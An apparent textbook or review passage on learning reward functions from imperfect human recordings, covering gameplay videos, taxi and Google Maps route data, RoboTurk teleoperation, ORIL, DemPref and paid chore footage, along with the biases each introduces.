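Overlays added to gameplay videos can mislead a reward learner that compares good and bad play. If the best players' channels all have a polished logo, a reward learned from ranked videos could favour the logo. Baker and colleagues filtered out footage with overlays. Magne and colleagues covered up only the controller, so their videos still include live chats, requests to subscribe and progress trackers. Progress trackers are especially risky because the learner could base its reward on the tracker instead of the play. Brown and colleagues had to hide the score in Atari games for the same reason.

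Nobody rated the players in these videos, and the titles are a poor guide to their skill. A video "for beginners" is often made by someone who knows the game well and is teaching it. At first, mainly speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, used on-screen controllers, though casual players now use them too. A speedrunner may let an enemy hit her because dodging would take longer. If a reward is learned from her play as if she were playing in the usual way, her skill makes the inference worse, because she takes the hit so consistently.

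The 818 people in the controller videos uploaded an average of 87 hours each, so a learner could try to estimate each person's skill and aims separately, as Beliaev and Pedarsani's method does. That would help account for differences between people, but not for how they chose which videos to upload.

### Where the rewards came from

These projects used very large numbers of recordings of non-experts, and most of them trained capable programs. Any rewards they used came from sources other than the recordings.

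| Project | What it learned from the recordings | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Muse | World model and policy | None |
| Jelley and colleagues | Policy | A fixed rule for comparing the clone's attempts |
| Baker and colleagues | Policy | Points for each item, set by hand |
| Fan and colleagues | Match between pictures and words | That match, plus a success bonus in eight of twelve tasks |
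| Magne and colleagues | Policy | None |

In each case, the researchers already knew what they wanted the program to do, so they didn't need to infer what the players wanted. The programs' success is therefore not evidence that the players' rewards can be inferred from the same recordings.

Baker and colleagues have published contractor data that could provide such evidence. They asked some contractors to collect as much wood as possible, others to build a house, and others to make a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. Someone could hide the instructions, infer a reward from the play, and check whether it matches the task. The pickaxe attempts would be the most interesting, because fewer than half succeeded and it is rare to have recorded keypresses from people who often fail at a known goal.

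### What the players agreed to

Free recordings saved Baker and colleagues more than a million dollars in contractors' pay. As such recordings become more valuable, it matters more what the players agreed to. The contractors answered an advertisement that said the data was for training AI models. The Bleeding Edge players accepted a licence agreement when they first logged in, and Jelley and colleagues' recordings date from 2020 to 2022, before either their study or Muse was published. An ethics board also approved their study, and they had an agreement with the game's studio, Ninja Theory. The people in the internet videos had made their play public, but someone who uploads a tutorial for other players hasn't necessarily agreed to its use in training a program.

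Protecting players' privacy can also make reward inference harder. Jelley and colleagues removed the Xbox user IDs from their data. Without an ID or some substitute, researchers can't tell which matches belong to the same person, so they can't fit a separate skill level or set of aims to each player. Lee and colleagues' World of Warcraft log avoids this problem by using random numbers that still show which entries belong to the same character.

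## Drivers' routes and robots operated by crowd workers

Drivers nearly always reach their destination, whereas only about one NetHack game in seventy ends in a win. Driving records therefore come from people who can do the task, and the open question is how they weigh time, safety, fuel and comfort. People who operate robots remotely have a clear goal but often lack the skill to achieve it. Anyone can pick up a drink can by hand, but few people can do it well with a mechanical arm that they steer with a phone.

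### What taxi drivers prefer

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method that later work on routes builds on. The researchers collected GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched them to a map of over 300,000 road segments, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles, then used a fifth of the rest for training and 7,403 for testing.

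They described each route by 22 counts, written f, such as the miles of interstate it contains and the number of left turns. A route's reward is θ · f, where θ holds a weight for each count. Following Abbeel and Ng, they looked for weights under which the model's routes have the same average counts as the drivers' routes. If the drivers make two left turns per trip on average, the model should too. But many different mixtures of routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the maximum entropy, which is the most evenly spread one that still matches, because any other mixture would favour some routes without evidence from the counts. The result is

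P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the routes that the model considers. This is the softmax choice model applied to whole routes. The program adjusts the weights until all the averages agree.

Suppose drivers choose equally often between a ten-minute route with one left turn and a ten-and-a-half-minute route without it. The model then assigns the left turn a penalty of 30 seconds. The unknown rationality parameter cancels out of the comparison. Ziebart and colleagues used this method to express their learned penalties in seconds. They also found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

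Other methods apply the softmax formula separately at each junction, which can distort the reward. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them begin on the same road, drivers with no preference will use each route a third of the time, so two-thirds of them will turn onto the shared road. A junction-by-junction model predicts that only half of drivers with no preference would do so, and the reward learned from their routes therefore wrongly favors that road.

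| Prediction method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from the speed of each road | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that makes the recorded route clearly the best | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Softmax over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Speed alone explains most of the drivers' choices, and the inferred preferences add about six percentage points. The experiment doesn't test non-experts, since taxi drivers know their city much better than most people.

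### A reward for every road

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from 110 million trips that ordinary drivers made over two weeks while using Google Maps navigation. The average car trip took 13 minutes and covered 9.7 km. The road network had 200 million segments.

Google infers a reward instead of cloning the drivers because the same reward works for all destinations. The correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a clone has to consider the destination at every junction, for every request. A reward gives each road segment one number, which Google can calculate once and store. An ordinary route-finding program can then add up the numbers.

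Ziebart and colleagues' method is slow at this scale because it must account for all possible routes to the destination. Barnes and colleagues used the softmax formula only for the first H steps away from the recorded route and assumed that the driver would take the best route after that. Their method is essentially maximum margin planning when H = 0, and it becomes Ziebart and colleagues' method when H has no limit. Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the unlimited version. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many options nearby and make only rough guesses beyond them, which resembles the planning limit that Jacob and colleagues used for chess.

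The final system recommended exactly the route the driver took on 49.6% of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a system that minimizes travel time with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in nine cities, the match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. Barnes and colleagues report these gains, about 7 and 11 percentage points, as relative improvements of 15.9% and 24.1%. The overlap between the recommended and recorded car routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%, so some of the improvement came from routes that had already been nearly right.

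For cars in the nine cities, the hand-set system matched 42.7% of trips. A reward with one weight for each road feature, such as surface or speed limit, raised this to 45.5%. Giving every road segment its own adjustment instead raised it to 49.3%, and adding a neural network to those adjustments raised it to 50.3%. The choice of inference method mattered much less, since Ziebart and colleagues' method reached 50.1% with the same form of reward.

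Many of these adjustments may correct errors in the map rather than describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but nobody closes the gate and drivers use the road, so the program learned a large positive reward for that segment. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch blocked by flexible posts as open to cars, and the program learned a large negative reward for it. These corrections improve directions as long as the road stays the same, but a bonus for one gated road in Nottingham can't help anywhere else, and it would mislead drivers if someone started closing the gate.

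### Habit, ignorance and the app's own suggestions

Ordinary drivers should be a better source of rewards than novices in a hard game like NetHack. A company that recommends routes is partly trying to satisfy its users' preferences. If most drivers accept an extra minute to avoid a narrow lane, the app should usually avoid it too, even if an expert driver would take it. A NetHack novice's preferences are useful only if they can be used to learn how to win. Driving is also within most people's ability, and a commuter who makes the same trip hundreds of times has many chances to compare roads.

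Habit weakens this argument. Suppose a new bypass saves two minutes, but 70% of drivers stay on the old road because they have always used it. If each minute of travel lowers a route's reward by 1 in the softmax formula, the learned reward includes a bonus for the old road worth 2.85 minutes. That bonus may be accurate for a commuter who finds a familiar road less tiring, but it is wrong for a visitor, who needs directions more than the commuter does.

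Drivers who have never heard of a bypass leave the same record as drivers who decided against it, just as a chess beginner who doesn't know a move appears to have rejected it. Traffic causes a similar error. Barnes and colleagues predicted travel times from past traffic, so a driver who avoids an unusual jam may seem to dislike the road. Jams that occur on different roads on different days should mostly average out over millions of trips, but a road nobody knows about will look bad in every trip.

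Drivers can learn about unfamiliar roads from the app, but its suggestions also influence the data. Suppose two routes are equally good and the app suggests the first. If 80% of drivers follow any suggestion and the rest choose at random, 90% take the first route. A learner that ignores the suggestion infers a strong preference for that route, with a fitted product of 2.20. The updated app then suggests the same route with more apparent justification, and the next trips seem to confirm the preference.

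Barnes and colleagues don't report how often people followed the app's suggestions. Over half of the trips differed from the route that the hand-set system would have chosen, but the live app may have suggested a different one. The test results can't show whether people followed the app either, because the test trips come from the same two weeks and the same navigation mode. A model that learned to predict people's obedience to the app would score well on them.

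Google could measure the effect by showing nearly equal routes in a random order and checking how much the order changes people's choices. Trips on which a driver ignores the suggested route are also more informative, since habit or preference must have outweighed the suggestion. Barnes and colleagues accept that, even after careful filtering, their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. The improvement in matching routes is large, but it is unclear how much of it reflects better knowledge of people's preferences.

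### Steering a robot with a phone

Robot controls make a task harder to demonstrate, a problem that drivers in their own cars don't have. *RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a website through which people operate a simulated robot arm. The user watches the arm in a browser and moves an iPhone, and the arm's hand copies the phone's movements. Because the simulation runs on a remote server, many people can work at once without special equipment. In a pilot, remote contractors produced 137.5 hours of recordings, with over 2,200 successful attempts, in 22 hours of use.

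The researchers compared four types of controls with eight university students. On average, sorting objects into bins took 151 seconds with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse, 90 with the phone and 79 with a virtual reality controller. The students had the same aim each time, but a learner that doesn't account for the controls would infer that the keyboard users were clumsier or in less of a hurry. Keyboards also tend to produce movements along one axis at a time, and a learner could mistake this for a preference.

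Distance to the server also affects completion times. Users in California took 24 to 28 seconds longer on average to complete the tasks through a server in China than through one in Oregon. A rationality parameter fitted to each person's data would therefore partly measure their internet connection.

RoboTurk uploads a recording after each successful attempt. This is sensible for cloning, but it leaves a reward learner with little evidence about failure. The researchers had already defined success for each task, and used the recordings to help programs learn the tasks rather than to infer a reward.

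### What the weaker operators' recordings were worth

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, used RoboTurk to compare operators of different skill. They grouped six people by experience into two "worse", two "okay" and two "better" operators. Each pair recorded 100 attempts at each task, 50 per person. The table shows how often clones of different groups succeeded at two simulated tasks, moving a drink can between bins and fitting a square nut onto a rod, which requires more precision. One type of clone used only the current situation, and the other also had a memory of earlier ones.

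| Operators | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and okay | 74.7% | 98.7% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Worse and better | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |

The worst operators' recordings can help or hurt, depending on the learner. On the nut task, adding them to the better operators' recordings lowered the success rate of the clone without memory from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised the rate of the clone with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. The clone with memory gained almost as much from the worst operators as from the okay ones. These gains came partly from having more data, since the mixtures contain twice as many attempts. In a separate dataset, 200 attempts by one experienced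 operator gave the clone with memory an 84.0% success rate, so good recordings were still more useful than the same number of mixed ones.

The researchers say memory helps because people's actions depend on their previous actions and the control device, not only on what they currently see. This causes the same problem for reward inference as chess players continuing an earlier plan. A person halfway through correcting an overshoot may look as if she wants to move away from the can.

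Mandlekar and colleagues also tried offline reinforcement learning, which in theory can separate good actions from bad ones in a mixed log. They gave it the true reward, a point for completing the task. On recordings from partly trained programs, one such method, batch-constrained Q-learning, moved the can successfully in 75.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for plain cloning. On recordings from the six people, the order reversed, with the offline method succeeding in 62.7% of attempts and cloning in 86.0%. On the nut task, the offline method succeeded in 14.0% and cloning in 52.7%. Cloning did better even on a set of human recordings with one success and one failure from each starting position.

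These results are some of the clearest evidence in the field that recordings of programs playing badly are a poor substitute for recordings of people playing badly. The study doesn't test reward inference directly, and its success rates somewhat overstate every method's performance because they are the best reached during each training run. But the results matter for methods such as TROFI and SPRINQL, because even the true reward wasn't enough to learn well from the human recordings.

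### Successes that nobody labelled

Robotics laboratories often have a few expert demonstrations and a large store of unlabelled recordings. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) proposed ORIL, a method that uses both. A neural network learns a reward R between 0 and 1 for each situation. Its loss is −log R for situations from the expert demonstrations and −log(1 − R) for those from the unlabelled recordings, so training raises the reward for situations that look like the experts' and lowers it for the rest. The network then assigns a reward to every step in both sets, and a program learns from these steps and their rewards by offline reinforcement learning.

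The main difficulty is that the loss treats every unlabelled attempt as a failure, though some succeed. The more good attempts the log contains, the more damage this does.

Żołna and colleagues correct for it with a method called positive-unlabelled learning. They assume that a share η of the unlabelled data consists of successes that resemble the experts' and that the rest are failures. Nobody has marked the failures, but their contribution to the loss must equal that of all the unlabelled data minus that of the successes. The expert recordings can stand in for the successes. The corrected loss is

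η · E[−log R] + U[−log(1 − R)] − η · E[−log(1 − R)]

where E is the average over expert situations and U the average over unlabelled ones.

For example, suppose a robot has to put a block into a slot. A quarter of the unlabelled attempts succeed, and the rest end with the block on the floor. If the network minimizes the loss exactly and η is 0.25, comparing one image from the start and one from the end of each attempt gives the following rewards.

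| Situation | Share of expert attempts | Share of unlabelled attempts | Reward without correction | Reward with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Block in the slot | 100% | 25% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Block on the floor | 0% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

The corrected reward is the probability that an attempt that reaches a given situation will succeed. Without the correction, the reward for the finished task falls as more of the unlabelled attempts in the log succeed. If they all succeeded, the uncorrected network would give the start and the finished task the same reward, 0.50.

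A worse danger in practice is that a large network trained on only a few expert recordings can memorize their exact images and give a reward of 0 to everything else, including identical successes by someone else. Żołna and colleagues randomly altered the training images to make memorizing harder. They also trained the reward on only half of the unlabelled data, so that the network couldn't memorize the labels for all the situations it later had to score.

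They tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated arm, each with 8,000 recorded attempts. About a quarter of the attempts succeeded, and the researchers labelled between 161 and 298 of these as expert demonstrations. The table gives average scores for two of the tasks.

| Training method | Sliding a block | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning the expert recordings only | 181 | 129 |
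| Reward of 1 for all expert situations and 0 for the others | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The correction helped in both tasks, though the sliding program still scored far less than it did with the true reward. ORIL was also less affected by bad recordings than cloning was. Doubling a simulated walking robot's data by adding only poor attempts barely changed ORIL's score, from 829 to 836, but lowered the score of a clone of all the recordings from 396 to 248. On a harder task, making a humanoid run, the extra bad data lowered ORIL's score from 349 to 254.

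Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, which is too high in the simplified example above. At that value, the loss for the finished task falls without limit as its reward approaches 1, so the formula does not protect against overconfidence. Their good results suggest that the method tolerates a rough choice of η, at least when the data are this clean.

Crowd workers' recordings would be a harder test. The researchers picked their expert sets from successful attempts in the same simulated logs, so the experts and the others had the same camera, robot and background. If a laboratory's experts worked under brighter lights than its crowd workers, the network could reward bright lights. To prevent this, Żołna and colleagues tried penalizing the network for rating experts' first ten images higher than other people's, since nobody has achieved anything by then. This did better than the positive-unlabelled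 correction at sliding a block, scoring 224, but much worse at stacking the banana, scoring 178.

The assumption that successful attempts resemble each other may also fail for people. A crowd worker can complete the task by nudging the block along the wall into the slot, yet encounter few situations that resemble an expert's.

### When people can't show what they want

ORIL needs at least a few good demonstrations. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, argue that people often can't provide them. Robot arms are hard to control because they have many joints, and the controls usually have fewer directions of movement than the robot. Even a perfect demonstration may show the wrong thing, because what people do can differ from what they want a machine to do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted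 a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do. This limits the earlier argument for drivers' records, because matching drivers is a good goal only where they would want a machine to do the same.

DemPref supplements demonstrations with questions about preferences. A person who can't steer a robot arm around a box can still watch two attempts and say which is better. Her answer also concerns the robot's behaviour rather than her own. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so learning from choices alone takes many questions.

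DemPref therefore starts with a demonstration and uses the softmax choice model to work out which combinations of reward weights make it plausible. It then picks pairs of trajectories for the person to compare, chosen so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining combinations as possible. In simulations, one demonstration and ten questions gave as much information about the true reward as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task.

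In the simulated arm task, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for this task, and that adding poor ones increases the program's confidence in the wrong weights, which the questions then have to correct.

They also ran a study in which 15 people taught a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a box. Each person used two systems. One inferred a reward from five demonstrations given with a keyboard, and the other used one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants thought the robot did the task better with the second system, and they preferred to use that system again. They didn't find it easier, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

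The robots that learned from demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the target. Palan and colleagues found that the inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one test layout, the box stood closer to the robot than it had during training, so staying away from it earned more reward than reaching the target. None of the demonstrations contained this mistake, which appeared only when a program optimized the reward in a new setting. A wider range of training layouts might have prevented it.

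### What an hour of recorded chores costs in 2026

Robot companies now want far more recordings than laboratories can make, and many of them pay people to film themselves doing housework. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) describes a man who cleans his kitchen with a phone strapped to his head and earns $80 for two hours of footage. People across India are doing similar work, as Hadid reported in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (2026).

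According to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of a Business Insider report, Shift pays recorders up to $30 an hour, while Human Archive mostly pays $1 to $10. Shift has more than 35,000 recorders in 15 countries and had paid out about $10 million in 2026. That would buy about 330,000 hours at its top rate, so the company has probably bought more.

The founder of Objectways, a company that collects and labels such footage, said that only about half of what his contractors send is usable (Yang, 2026, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*). If a company pays $10 for every hour it receives, a usable hour costs $20 before labeling. Some companies pass the cost of unusable footage on to the workers. A couple in Pasadena received nothing for a cooking video because steam had hidden the food, according to the Los Angeles Times.

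The footage is still cheap compared with building a robot and hiring someone to operate it. China does that too, in more than 40 state-owned centres where people control robots through virtual reality headsets. But each extra hour of footage costs money, unlike an extra hour of game logs, because people would have washed the dishes anyway but wouldn't have recorded it. The rates in Los Angeles are higher than the $20 an hour that Baker and colleagues paid their Minecraft contractors.

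Recording enough data is expensive even at low hourly rates. One supplier, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people, and its head of robotics data told Yang that robots will probably need "billions of hours". At $1 an hour, a billion hours would cost $1 billion. Inc. Russia also quotes an investor who warns that nobody knows how much data a reliable robot needs, and notes that companies may be able to replace some recordings with simulations.

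For reward inference, data from people paid to do chores has some advantages over game logs and data from remotely operated robots. The workers use their own hands, so clumsy controls don't hide their skill, and the buyer knows what they were asked to do. Some companies also have workers describe their actions as they go, as ByteDance did with the annotators for *Game-TARS*.

But payment changes what people do. Clips for the Los Angeles job must last at least two minutes, which gives people a reason to take longer over small tasks. After steam cost the couple in Pasadena their fee, they stopped cooking steamy dishes on camera. A learner trained only on their later videos could infer that they dislike steamed food.
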